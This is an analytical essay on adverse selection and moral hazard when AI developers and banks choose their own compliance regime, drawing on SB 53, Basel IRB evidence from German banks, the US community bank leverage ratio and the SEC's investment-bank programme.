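# Adverse selection when AI developers choose their own compliance regime

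## How a choice of regime sorts firms by risk

Some laws and voluntary schemes let a firm choose which form of regulation applies to it. Banks, power plants and chemical companies have had such choices, and AI developers are starting to get them. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, requires developers to report serious safety incidents to a state office. A developer can follow the state's reporting procedure or declare that it will follow a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. California has also set up a voluntary tier of credentialed auditors. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, no developer has to submit to an audit, but one that does can point to it if somebody later sues over harm.

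A compliance regime is a complete set of duties, checks and penalties that a regulator applies to a firm. A regulatory menu is a set of regimes from which each firm picks one. The worry is that the most dangerous firms will pick whichever regime burdens them least. The hope is that careful firms will volunteer to answer for their results, because they expect good ones, and will thereby identify themselves as careful. Either can happen, depending on how heavily each regime burdens each kind of firm, and simple arithmetic can largely show which to expect.

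### Three kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) provides the usual way to classify regimes, which is by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. A rule can apply to the firm's planning, its actions, or the results of those actions.

An outcome standard sets the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. China has one for generative AI. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, requires that at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output contain none of 31 listed safety risks. This test score is a proxy for real-world harm. Liability applies the same idea more directly, since the developer pays when its model does damage and decides for itself how to avoid it.

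A prescriptive control specifies the measures a firm must take. The same Chinese document contains many such controls. Providers must filter all training data before using it, and the person who labels a piece of data must not also review the label. A provider has to take both precautions even if its model would pass the output test without them.

A management-based rule requires a firm to write, follow and document its own risk plan. California's SB 53 is mostly a rule of this kind. It applies to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The statute lists ten topics the framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the use of outside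 assessors and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The developer decides what the framework says about each topic. Moses observes that nothing in the law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier laws that are also based on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

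Making firms plan may be a legislature's best option when results are hard to measure and firms differ. According to Coglianese and Lazer, outcome standards need results that the regulator can measure at reasonable cost. Prescriptive controls need an industry with similar firms and stable technology, since otherwise the regulator will prescribe the wrong thing. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that general-purpose AI meets neither condition. Its uses are too many and too changeable for a uniform performance test, and its bad outputs are often too numerous or too ill-defined for an outsider to monitor. They allow exceptions where the danger is specific. For instance, a rule could require a chatbot to give out a crisis hotline when a user asks how to hurt themselves.

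This is a reasonable argument for management-based rules. But such rules rely on the firm's superior knowledge of its own risks, and Coglianese and Lazer concede that firms have no particular motive to reveal that knowledge.

### Hidden risk types

A developer's risk type is how dangerous its models and practices are. For frontier AI, it seems safe to assume that the developer knows this better than the regulator does. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its regulatory recommendations on this assumption, describing regulators as having limited expertise and access to information, and developers as having incentives that diverge from the public interest.

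Waiting to see a developer's track record doesn't help a regulator much when the harm is rare. Suppose a safe developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year and a risky one has a 5% chance. After ten years, the safe developer has about a 90% chance of a clean record and the risky one about a 60% chance. Results are also partly luck, as *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) points out about lenders. How many borrowers default depends on the lender's algorithm but also on who applies and how the economy does, so a regulator who looks only at defaults may punish bad luck. The weakness of track records makes a firm's choice of regime more attractive as evidence.

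Economists have studied this sort of evidence for half a century, mostly with used cars and insurance. The starting point is Akerlof (1970), *The Market for "Lemons"*. In its example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and owners know the quality of their own car but buyers don't. Buyers value any given car at one and a half times what its owner does, so selling any car could benefit both sides. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2, for which buyers will pay at most three-quarters of p. Since this is less than the asking price whatever p is, no cars are sold.

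Akerlof argues that as the premium for medical insurance rises, the people who still apply are increasingly sure they will need the cover. This is adverse selection, in which riskier parties are the most drawn to an option. He also gives an example of favourable selection, in which safer parties are the most drawn. American group medical insurance "picks out the healthy", because people generally need to be in adequate health to hold the job that provides it. Both examples concern medical insurance, so the product alone doesn't determine whether selection is adverse or favourable.

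Akerlof lists guarantees among the institutions that ease adverse selection, since they move the risk of a bad product from the buyer to the seller. The hope is that only sellers of good cars can afford to give them. An outcome standard is rather like a guarantee that a developer gives the public.

Akerlof's traders face a single price, whereas the customers in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) choose from a menu of contracts. Some customers are more likely to have accidents than others, but they are otherwise identical and insurers can't tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium both kinds buy the same contract, and in a separating equilibrium they buy different ones. Pooling can't last in this market, because a rival can always offer slightly less cover at a better price, which only low-risk customers will want. If an equilibrium exists, it is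 a pair of contracts, one offering full cover at a high price and the other partial cover at a low price. The partial cover is limited just enough that high-risk customers prefer to pay for full cover. Low-risk customers reveal themselves by going partly uninsured, which high-risk customers would mind more. They are worse off than they would be if there were no high-risk customers, and the high-risk customers gain nothing from their loss.

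Some of this doesn't transfer to regulation. Pooling fails in the insurance market because competitors lure away the low-risk customers, but a government that sets all the options has no such competitor. Firms of different risk types can therefore go on choosing the same regime indefinitely. One passing remark does transfer, that the information in a customer's choice "depends on all the other insurance policies offered". Likewise, what a developer reveals by accepting an outcome standard depends on the alternative it turned down.

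### A cost model

The following model is an illustration with made-up numbers, in millions of dollars a year. A developer has a probability r of causing serious harm in a year. Under an outcome standard it pays a running cost c, for testing, record-keeping and the like. If it causes harm, there is a chance d that the regulator detects the harm and imposes a penalty L. Its expected cost is

c + d·r·L.

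Under prescriptive controls it pays K(r), the cost of carrying out the required measures. K may depend on r, because a risky firm may have further to go. The developer takes whichever regime is cheaper, so what it gains by choosing the outcome standard is

G(r) = K(r) − c − d·r·L.

A slightly riskier developer faces a higher expected penalty, which rises by d·L for each unit of r. Its controls may also cost more. If their cost, K, rises by more than d·L per unit of r, riskier developers gain more from the outcome standard and are more inclined to choose it. If K rises by less, they are less inclined to choose it.

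Three cases show the range. In each, c = 5, L = 1,000, and r is 1% for the safe firm and 5% for the risky firm.

| Case | d | Controls, safe firm | Controls, risky firm | Outcome standard, safe firm | Outcome standard, risky firm | Who takes the outcome standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 1 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 55 | Safe firm only |
| (b) | 0.4 | 30 | 30 | 9 | 25 | Both |
| (c) | 0.2 | 6 | 60 | 7 | 15 | Risky firm only |

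In case (a), controls cost every firm the same and detection is certain. The risky firm would rather pay 30 for controls than face an expected penalty of 50, so only the safe firm chooses the outcome standard, which therefore benefits from favourable selection.

Case (b) changes only the chance of detection. The safe firm still gains more from choosing the outcome standard (21, against 5 for the risky firm), but now both firms choose it, so a regulator who sees only their choices cannot tell them apart. With these numbers, the risky firm chooses the outcome standard when d is below 0.5. This seems to me the most worrying case for AI, because a regulator would see every developer volunteering to answer for its results and might well take that as good news.

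In case (c), by contrast, the risky firm chooses the outcome standard and the safe firm stays with the controls, which is adverse selection. The safe firm already operates the controls, so certifying them costs it 6, while the risky firm would have to rebuild its practices at a cost of 60. The controls therefore cost the risky firm 54 more than the safe firm, while its expected penalty is only 8 higher. Better detection doesn't reverse the sorting, because even at d = 1 the risky firm would pay 55 under the outcome standard, still less than 60. But it does lower the cost to the public. If L equals the damage done, a risky firm facing certain detection pays for all of its harm on average, so its choice of regime is not a concern. At d = 0.2 it pays for only a fifth of that harm, and the public bears the rest.

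Some real controls look more like (a) and others more like (c), and the two Chinese requirements differ in this way. The cost of filtering all training data depends largely on how much data there is, which has no obvious connection with risk. Separating labellers from reviewers costs nothing extra for providers that already do it. If those are the careful providers, K rises with risk.

Adding an option can also make firms' choices less informative. Suppose that in case (a) the regulator also lets developers write their own rules, at a cost of 8 for either type. The safe firm leaves the outcome standard, which costs it 15, and the risky firm leaves the controls, which cost it 30. Both now write their own rules, so the regulator can no longer tell them apart by their choice. A management-based option is especially likely to have this effect if developers can write plans close to what they already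 do, because the option is then cheap for both types. Regulators can try to set the terms of a menu so that the types choose differently, and there is a body of theory on how to do this, but they first need some idea of these costs.

### Selection and moral hazard

Everything so far has been selection, in which each firm's r stays fixed and only its choice of regime varies. Moral hazard is when a firm takes less care, or reports less truthfully, because of the regime it is under. Rothschild and Stiglitz distinguish the two in insurance, noting that insurers limit how much cover a customer can buy partly because a fully covered customer might come to have an interest in the accident happening.

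The model can show both. Suppose the risky firm could reduce its r from 5% to 1% by spending money on safety. Under the outcome standard with d = 1, this would save it 40 in expected penalties, so it will spend up to 40. With d = 0.4, the saving is 16. If the work costs 25, the firm does it when d = 1 but not when d = 0.4. Under prescriptive controls at a flat 30, extra safety work saves the firm nothing, so it will do only what the rules list.

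Reporting works in a similar way, except that a firm can lower its own d by hiding incidents. If it can get d down from 1 to 0.4, the safe firm saves 6 and the risky firm saves 30, so riskier firms gain more from concealment. A risky firm that expects to hide its incidents also expects to pay little under the outcome standard, so it will join, turning case (a) into case (b). Provisions against concealment therefore matter more than they might appear to. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protects employees who report dangers.

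Selection and moral hazard can look identical to an outside observer. If developers under an outcome standard have more accidents than developers under prescriptive controls, risky developers may have chosen the outcome standard, or ordinary developers may have chosen it and then grown careless. To tell these apart, an observer needs to know what the same firms would have done without the option. The closest available substitute is usually to compare a firm's conduct before it joined with that of similar firms that never had the choice. The two problems also need different remedies. The regulator can address selection by changing the menu or restricting who may choose from it. Changing who joins won't fix carelessness that begins after firms join, so in that case the regulator has to inspect more or penalise more.

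### What an observer can infer

Real choices are noisier than the model's, so a firm's choice should shift an observer's estimate of its risk but not settle it. Suppose 30 of every 100 firms are risky, and that 90% of safe firms and 60% of risky firms join a voluntary scheme. Then 63 safe firms and 18 risky ones join, while 7 safe firms and 12 risky ones refuse, so 22% of the 81 joiners are risky, compared with 63% of the 19 refusers.

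Refusing to join is much stronger evidence about a firm's risk than joining. A risky firm is four times as likely as a safe one to refuse, so a refusal raises the estimated chance that a firm is risky from 30% to 63%. Joining lowers it only from 30% to 22%, because most firms of both types join. But more than a third of the refusers are safe, and more risky firms join (18) than refuse (12), so a regulator who eased scrutiny of the joiners to pursue the refusers would miss most of the risky firms.

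All this assumes that the observer knows the joining rates. If 80% of safe firms join rather than 90%, the share of risky firms among refusers drops from 63% to 46%. If the original rates are reversed, so that 60% of safe firms and 90% of risky ones join, the share drops to 10%, and refusal is evidence that a firm is safe.

An insurer can estimate such rates from thousands of customers and their later claims, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, too few for a reliable estimate. With three safe developers and two risky ones joining at the original rates, there is a 36% chance that both risky developers join and a 27% chance that at least one safe developer refuses, so a single round of choices could easily suggest the wrong pattern. No one can check the guesses against later harms, as an insurer would with claims, because these harms are so rare that a risky developer may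 never cause one. Competitors also watch each other, so their choices probably aren't independent and provide even less evidence than five separate decisions would.

### Limited assets, mistaken beliefs and other motives

A firm cannot pay more than it owns. If its assets are W, the largest penalty it can pay is the smaller of L and W, and its expected cost under the outcome standard becomes c + d·r·min(L, W). In case (a), the risky firm avoided the outcome standard because it would have cost 55, compared with 30 for controls. If that firm has assets of only 400, the cost falls to 25, so it chooses the outcome standard, and the choice of regime no longer separates risky firms from safe ones. Any risky firm with assets below 500 would do the same. Limited assets also weaken the firm's incentive to take care, since cutting r from 5% to 1% now saves it 16 instead of 40. Prescriptive controls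 avoid this problem because the firm pays for them before any harm occurs.

The law can cap a firm's liability well below the amount that would bankrupt it. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion from a single incident, and limits the civil penalty to $1 million per violation. That penalty applies to violations such as breaking one's own framework or failing to report an incident, so it isn't an outcome standard or a measure of what a developer would owe for a catastrophe. But if a legislature attached the same cap to an outcome standard, L in the model would be 1 instead of 1,000. If detection were certain, the expected cost would then be 5.01 for the safe firm and 5.05 for the risky one, a difference too small for any menu to sort firms by.

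Developers may also misjudge their own risk. A developer chooses a regime based on what it believes its r to be, so in case (a) a risky developer that puts its own r below 2.5% will sincerely choose the outcome standard. Rothschild and Stiglitz consider a version of this problem in which drinkers know that drinking raises the accident rate but not how it affects them personally. They show that their analysis still holds if beliefs are right on average, meaning that people who estimate their risk at a given figure do have that risk on average. This assumption may be reasonable for insurance, but it is harder to accept for frontier AI, because a developer learns about its own risk largely by testing, and a developer that tests badly will find fewer problems. If poor testing goes along with poor safety, the riskiest firms misjudge their risk the most, and the outcome standard attracts the developers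 that believe they are safe.

Finally, factors unrelated to risk, such as a firm's size, also affect its choice. A small safe developer that has to build a testing and legal team from nothing might have a running cost of 25 under the outcome standard instead of 5. In case (a) its expected total would then be 35, so it would choose the controls, as the risky firm does. Politics can have as large an effect. A risky developer that values a government's goodwill at more than 25 will join the outcome standard in case (a) despite the expected penalty. A safe developer may also refuse a scheme because it objects to the regulator having the power at all.

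These motives don't always make the choice uninformative about risk. Rothschild and Stiglitz found that insurance customers can sort themselves by risk even when they all hold the same belief about their chance of an accident, provided they differ in something correlated with risk, such as how much they dislike uncertainty. Likewise, if small developers were on average more dangerous, a choice driven purely by size would still carry information about danger. But someone would first have to establish that link, and it is hard to see how with so few developers. The same difficulty applies to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers could sign in full, in part or not at all. A refusal might reflect danger, expense or a disagreement with the EU, and the refusal alone doesn't show which.

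## Bank capital: internal models or a standard formula

Banking provides the large samples that frontier AI lacks. From 2007, some 1,600 banks in Germany alone could choose between two sets of capital rules. Company loans also default often enough for economists to compare banks' estimates of loan risk with actual defaults.

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Without regulation, banks tend to hold too little capital because governments insure deposits and often rescue banks that fail. The Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors from many countries, therefore sets minimum standards, which national authorities turn into law. Its first accord, in 1988, sorted assets into a few broad groups and set a fixed capital requirement for each. As *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann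 and Vig, 2021) recounts, critics soon pointed out that riskier loans within a group earned more interest but required no more capital, so banks had an incentive to choose them.

### The choice under Basel II

The second accord, Basel II, responded by giving banks a choice of approaches. Under the standard approach, a bank uses fixed risk weights. A risk weight is the percentage of a loan that counts towards the capital requirement, and for a loan to a company with no external credit rating, it is 100%. Under the internal ratings-based approach (IRB), the bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and a Basel formula turns the estimate into a risk weight. In the foundation version of IRB, the bank supplies only this estimate. In the advanced version, it also estimates other inputs, such as how much of a loan it would lose after a default.

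The fixed weights resemble a prescriptive control. IRB is closer to a management-based rule because the bank designs its own system for judging risk, but the system's output also determines how much capital the bank must hold. A supervisor has to approve the models first. German banks had to show that they had already used a model internally for at least three years.

Minimum capital is 8% of risk-weighted assets, so a bank with €100 million of corporate loans needs €8 million at a risk weight of 100%. In 2004 the Basel Committee published illustrative weights for the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, assuming that a bank loses 45% of a loan when the borrower defaults. For these loans, the weights give the following requirements.

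| Reported default probability | Risk weight | Capital required | Compared with the standard approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 114.86% | €9.19 million | €1.19 million more |
| 1% | 92.32% | €7.39 million | €0.61 million less |
| 0.5% | 69.61% | €5.57 million | €2.43 million less |
| 0.25% | 49.47% | €3.96 million | €4.04 million less |
| 0.1% | 29.65% | €2.37 million | €5.63 million less |

A bank that lowers its reported default probability from 1% to 0.5% cuts its requirement by a quarter, from €7.39 million to €5.57 million, without changing any loans. Newer tables have lower weights throughout. For example, the Saudi central bank's *Illustrative Risk Weights Calculated Under the Internal Ratings-Based (IRB) Approach* (2022) assumes a 40% loss and gives weights of 82.06% and 61.88% for the same two probabilities, which is still a reduction of a quarter.

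For the safest borrowers, required capital is most sensitive to the estimated probability of default. Lowering the estimate by 0.1 percentage points saves about €0.55 million of capital when the starting point is 0.5%, but only about €0.15 million when it is 2%. A bank that wanted to save capital would therefore gain most by underestimating the risk of its safest borrowers.

Understating the default probability would also be hard to catch. Suppose the book consists of 200 loans of equal size, the true default probability is 1% and the bank reports 0.5%. There would then be two defaults a year on average instead of one. But if defaults are independent, a bank that correctly reports 0.5% would also have two or more defaults in 26% of years.

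The IRB risk weight reaches 100% at a default probability of roughly 1.3%. If every bank reported honestly, IRB would lower capital requirements for those with safer borrowers than that and raise them for those with riskier ones, so it would attract the safer lenders. This is the favourable selection a regulator would hope for. But a bank whose true default probability is 2% can also gain if it can get away with reporting 1%, since it would then need €7.39 million of capital instead of the €8 million required under the standard formula. If banks have enough room to report optimistic estimates, both kinds want IRB, and a regulator can no longer infer much about a bank's loans from its decision to join.

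### Size decided who joined

In practice, cost largely determined which banks chose internal models. Of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied, 45 applied for IRB, and those 45 made about half of the loans in the sample. Their average assets in 2006 were €133 billion, compared with €1.33 billion for the banks that stayed with the standard approach.

As a rough calculation, suppose a bank's honest estimate is 0.5%, so that IRB frees €2.43 million of capital per €100 million of loans, and that capital costs the bank five percentage points a year more than borrowing. IRB then saves about €0.12 million a year per €100 million of loans. If the models, data and staff cost €10 million a year, the bank needs a loan book of more than €8 billion to break even. The five points and the €10 million are made up, but any large fixed cost has the same effect: a small bank with excellent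 loans stays out, while a very large bank with mediocre loans may come in.

The regulators knew that the systems would be expensive and set the formula so that capital requirements would be slightly lower on average under IRB. The reduction was small for a bank that estimated its risks honestly. The IRB banks' loans that were still under the standard approach had an average risk weight of 61.6% after allowing for collateral. Behn and colleagues calculate that the IRB formula would have given 59% for those loans, based on the banks' own default estimates.

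The joiners also had thinner capital, with equity averaging 4.2% of assets, against 6.4% for the rest. In economic theory, thinly capitalised banks are the most tempted to understate risk. Their assets are again limited, so they have little to lose if their loans go bad or a regulator punishes them for misreporting. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) takes this argument from a 2008 model by Jürg Blum.

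The 4.2% may reflect bank size rather than weak banks seeking out IRB. The banks that could afford the models were big, and big banks may run with less equity than small ones. Averages across all German banks cannot separate these two explanations. That would require comparing large banks that joined with similar large banks that could have joined but didn't.

### What the German banks reported

The evidence on how banks behaved after adopting internal models is much better. Behn and colleagues tracked the 45 IRB banks' company loans from 2008 to 2012 in the German central bank's credit register, which covers loans of at least €1.5 million.

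The study relies on the time banks took to move their loans to IRB. A bank that opted in had to move nearly all its loans, usually within five years, but it did so one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved each model. For several years, it therefore had some loans under IRB and others waiting. It reported default probabilities for both, but a lower probability reduced the capital requirement only for the IRB loans.

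In every year of the study, borrowers under IRB defaulted more often than the banks had estimated. Over the whole period, the average estimate was 1.8% and the actual default rate was 2.6%. The banks overestimated defaults on the waiting loans, with an average estimate of 2.6% and an actual rate of 2.2%. In an earlier version of the study, published under the same title at the European Central Bank, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) found that banks underpredicted default rates under IRB by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

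The recession can't be the main explanation for the underprediction on IRB loans, although models built on past data will miss a downturn. The same banks' estimates for the waiting loans were about right in 2008, at the worst of the recession, and the underprediction on IRB loans continued after the economy recovered.

Comparing averages could still mislead if the two groups of loans went to different kinds of company. The main test in the 2021 text (final version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022) therefore compares estimates for the same company in the same year. For example, a machine-tool maker might borrow from two banks, one that has moved the loan to IRB and one that is waiting for approval. Both banks estimate the chance that the company defaults within a year. In the test, the IRB estimates were 22% to 29% lower. At the median default probability of 0.38%, correcting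 an error of that size would raise required capital from 5.19% of an unsecured loan to between 5.85% and 6.09%.

Interest rates showed the opposite pattern. Behn and colleagues inferred the rates for a smaller set of loans from companies' accounts and repayment schedules. The rates averaged 8.8% on IRB loans and 7.9% on waiting loans, and the IRB rate was also higher when they compared loans to the same company. Supervisors didn't see these rates. A bank that charges more for a loan while telling its supervisor that the borrower is safer probably knows something about the borrower's risk that it isn't reporting.

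The underestimates were also proportionally largest where a lower estimate reduces required capital most. Behn and colleagues divided the IRB loans into four equal groups by reported default probability. In the safest-looking group, where the formula is steepest, the average estimate was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%, about nine times as high. In the riskiest group, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the estimate. Replacing the estimates with actual default rates would have raised required capital on the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The safest-looking group accounted for €24.4 billion of that increase.

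Thinly capitalised banks estimated lower default probabilities than better capitalised ones for the same company in the same year, as Blum's model would predict. The underprediction disappeared among loans from the best capitalised banks. More surprisingly, larger IRB banks understated these probabilities less than smaller ones. Behn and colleagues suggest that the largest banks may have had other ways to lower their capital requirements.

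The underprediction was concentrated in new lending. Banks' estimates for existing customers didn't change significantly when their loans moved to IRB, and a sudden fall would have been easy to notice. For loans made in the year after the reform, the estimates underpredicted defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and by 1 point more in 2010, than for loans made in the year before it. For loans still under the standard approach, it made no significant difference whether they were made before or after the reform. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, but they think loan officers may have left out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's management.

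These results are strong evidence of moral hazard in how banks behaved under the regime, but almost no evidence about selection, meaning which banks chose it. Every default estimate in the comparison comes from one of the 45 banks that had opted in, so the results would look the same whether those 45 were the most honest banks in Germany or the least. The other 1,558 might have done the same with models of their own.

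The waiting loans are an unusually good counterfactual because they show what the same banks reported when they gained nothing from reporting a low figure. The comparison isn't perfect, because supervisors used those figures when deciding whether to approve a model, which gave banks reason to be particularly careful with them. Some of the difference between the two sets of estimates may therefore come from extra care before approval rather than optimism after it. But that extra care can't explain why IRB estimates fell short of actual defaults.

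### Better measurement and other explanations

Banks have a reasonable defence of lower risk weights. The old weights were crude, and a bank that measures risk properly will find that many of its borrowers are safer than the standard approach assumes. Its capital requirement should then fall, which was part of the purpose of Basel II.

The German data allow a direct test, because better measurement should bring estimates closer to actual defaults. The IRB models were slightly better at telling which companies would default and which wouldn't, but their estimates were too low overall. A supervisor who checks only how the models rank borrowers would miss this error, which matters because capital requirements depend on the level of the estimates.

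Mariathasan and Merrouche looked for the same thing across countries, using annual accounts from 2004 to 2010 for 115 banks in 21 OECD countries. All of the banks eventually received IRB approval. After approval, the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets fell by 0.029, from an average of 0.515. For the average bank, this raised the reported capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% with no new capital.

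Mariathasan and Merrouche consider four reasons for the fall. Banks might have moved into safer assets, measured risk better, made honest modelling errors, or chosen their assumptions to save capital. The evidence on safer assets is mixed. When they control for types of loan, the average effect loses statistical significance in one version of the test, though the sample also shrinks to 148 annual observations. The fall remains among weakly capitalised banks.

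Banks that failed or needed a rescue during the financial crisis provide a test of whether IRB measured risk more accurately. If it did, reported risk should have risen as these banks approached failure. Reported risk rose at the banks that hadn't yet adopted IRB but not at those that had, and it fell at the weakly capitalised adopters. This is fairly strong evidence against the explanation that IRB simply measured risk better, although it comes only from banks that got into trouble in a single crisis.

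The fall in risk weights was smaller in countries with stronger rules on external audit, and larger where supervisors had many IRB banks to oversee. Honest error should not vary with oversight in this way. However, the number of IRB banks is only a proxy for weak supervision, since countries with many of them also differ from others in other ways. Mariathasan and Merrouche also checked whether weakly capitalised banks had worse models, which should have left them with more bad loans, and found no such increase. But they point out that a bank that understates its risk may also be slow to admit that a loan has gone bad, so the lack of an increase could itself be the result of misreporting.

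They conclude that strategic modelling accounts for part of the fall, which seems about right. As in the German study, all the banks in the sample eventually joined, so the results concern what banks did after approval and cannot show whether weak banks were keener to apply.

One more innocent explanation is a version of the winner's curse, which can occur without any bank deliberately understating risk. Several banks assess a company, the most optimistic one offers the best terms and gets the loan, and its overly optimistic estimate is the one that reaches the supervisor. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have played some part, but the higher interest rates on IRB loans are hard to reconcile with it, because an optimistic lender should charge less.

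Rigid rules are another possible explanation, but the German data point against it. Banks had to stick to approved models, and a supervisor might object if loan officers overrode them too often. If rigidity were to blame, giving banks more discretion should have helped. Loans under the advanced version of IRB, which gives banks more discretion, instead had lower risk weights and higher losses than loans under the foundation version, although the sample was too small to confirm the difference in the stricter tests. Mariathasan and Merrouche found no additional fall in risk weights for banks with approval for the advanced version.

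In the German study, the understatement was smaller for the few companies that had an external credit rating, which suggests that such ratings help. Behn and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the supervisor's ability to compare the bank's figure with the external rating.

### The output floor

The Basel Committee still let banks choose between internal models and the standard approach, but limited what they could gain from the choice. Its 2017 reforms set minimum values for estimated default probabilities, tightened the rules on how banks estimate them, and introduced an output floor. Under the floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. Basel II had an earlier, temporary floor based on the 1988 rules, set at 95% for the first year of the foundation internal ratings-based approach.

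Suppose that a bank holds only the €100 million loan book, with a standard requirement of €8 million. The floor is then €5.8 million, which on the 2004 weights is the requirement for a reported default probability of about 0.55%. The bank gains nothing by reporting a lower probability than that. But if its true figure is 1%, reporting 0.55% cuts its requirement by nearly €1.6 million.

The floor applies to low estimates whether they are true or false. An honest bank whose borrowers have a default probability of 0.1% would need €2.37 million without the floor and €5.8 million with it. The banks that regulators should most want to attract to IRB therefore lose the most from the floor. But it also limits the harm from a wrong model, because no bank can cut its requirement by more than 27.5%.

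Adoption has been slow. The EU's floor began at 50% in January 2025 and rises each year, to 55% in 2026 and eventually 72.5% in 2030. At 55%, the floor for the example would be only €4.4 million. The UK delayed its version until January 2027, also with 72.5% due in 2030. Meanwhile, the European Central Bank has scrutinized the models themselves in a review that began in 2017 and involved more than 200 on-site examinations.

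The US adopted a stricter rule earlier. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its largest banks have had to satisfy the standard requirement as well as the modelled one. This works like a floor set at 100% of the standard requirement, so banks gain little from an optimistic model. In March 2026, the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC proposed a single set of risk-based requirements for the largest banks, which other banks could choose to adopt (*Regulatory Capital Rule*, 2026).

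### A simple rule for small banks

Since 2020, American regulators have also let small banks choose a simpler test, the Community Bank Leverage Ratio. It divides a bank's core capital (tier 1 capital, mostly shareholders' equity) by its average total assets. If the result is above a set threshold, the bank counts as having met all its capital requirements and no longer has to calculate or report risk-weighted assets.

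The regulators lowered the threshold from 9% to 8%, the least that Congress allows, effective 1 July 2026. To qualify, a bank must also have less than $10 billion in assets, trading assets and liabilities of at most 5% of total assets, and off-balance-sheet exposures, such as promises to lend, of at most 25%. A bank that stops qualifying now has four quarters to meet the requirements again, as long as its ratio stays above 7%. It can't use this grace period for more than eight quarters in any five years.

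These entry conditions deal with the most obvious form of adverse selection. A rule that ignores risk ought to appeal to banks with risky assets, but a bank with a large trading book isn't eligible. The level of the threshold is a second protection. To count as well capitalised under the ordinary rules, a bank needs tier 1 capital of 8% of its risk-weighted assets, whereas the simple rule now requires 8% of all its assets. The simple rule therefore requires more capital unless a bank's average risk weight is above roughly 100%. According to the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, it would require less capital for just five of the 1,768 eligible banks that had not adopted it.

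In return, banks get less paperwork, but many don't think that's worth having. In mid-2025, when the threshold was still 9%, 84% of community banks qualified, but only 48% of those had opted in, a share that has barely changed since 2020. Among qualifying banks, 57% of those with less than $500 million in assets used the simple rule, compared with 28% of those with more than $1 billion. Fixed costs seem to push small US banks into the simple rule, much as they kept small German banks out of the complicated regime.

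Uptake also rises with capital. Among individual banks that met the size and activity limits, 31% of those with a leverage ratio between 9% and 10% had opted in, compared with 57% of those above 12%. A bank with plenty of spare capital gives up little by accepting a higher requirement, while one close to the threshold risks having to rebuild its reporting systems after a bad year. The agencies used this pattern to predict that the cut to 8% would bring in 323 more banks, though they admit the estimate is imprecise. When the threshold fell temporarily to 8% in 2020, 141 more banks joined, and 194 left between the end of that year and the return to 9% in 2022. The pandemic and the newness of the scheme make those figures hard to interpret.

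*Regulatory Simplification and Bank Lending* (Pappas, Petropoulou and Ongena, 2026), an independent analysis, also found that small banks were more likely to adopt the simple rule, as were banks that concentrate on lending. But it found that compliance costs and strong financial performance explained little of the choice, which complicates the paperwork explanation. Banks also switched in and out of the rule, so whether a bank uses it at any one date is a weak guide to what kind of bank it is.

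A bank that adopts the simple rule faces the 1988 incentive to take risk in its purest form, since a riskier loan needs no more capital than a safe one. Pappas and colleagues compared adopters with a constructed group of similar banks and found that adoption was associated with 31% higher growth in small-business and farm lending. The growth came from banks that ran down their spare capital after adopting the rule. However, default and loss rates stayed low, and the extra risk was confined to loans with a government guarantee. This result is much milder than the German one. A bank under the simple rule can take more risk, but it can't lower its capital requirement by reporting less risk, because the requirement doesn't depend on reported risk.

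Lowering the threshold makes it more important to know which banks join. The Federal Reserve (2025) estimates that the same increase in the leverage ratio reduces the annual probability of failure by 0.02 percentage points at a low-risk community bank and by 0.28 points, fourteen times as much, at a high-risk one. A supervisor can't tell from the leverage ratio which kind of bank has opted in, because the ratio doesn't reflect what assets a bank holds.

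## The SEC's voluntary supervision of investment banks, 2004 to 2008

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began letting the brokerage businesses of large investment banks calculate their required capital with internal models, much as German banks would under Basel II, if the parent company accepted SEC supervision. The five largest investment banks all joined this Consolidated Supervised Entity programme. By the end of September 2008 one of them was bankrupt, commercial banks had bought or agreed to buy two others, and the SEC had closed the programme.

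### Capital relief in exchange for supervision

The SEC's legal authority covered broker-dealers, companies that trade securities for customers and for themselves. A group like Lehman Brothers owned one or more broker-dealers alongside hundreds of other subsidiaries. Erik Sirri, who ran the responsible SEC division from 2006 to 2009, says in the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2021) that the SEC had no power over the parent company, even though losses elsewhere in a group could bring down a healthy broker-dealer. He says the SEC had learned of this risk when the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert failed.

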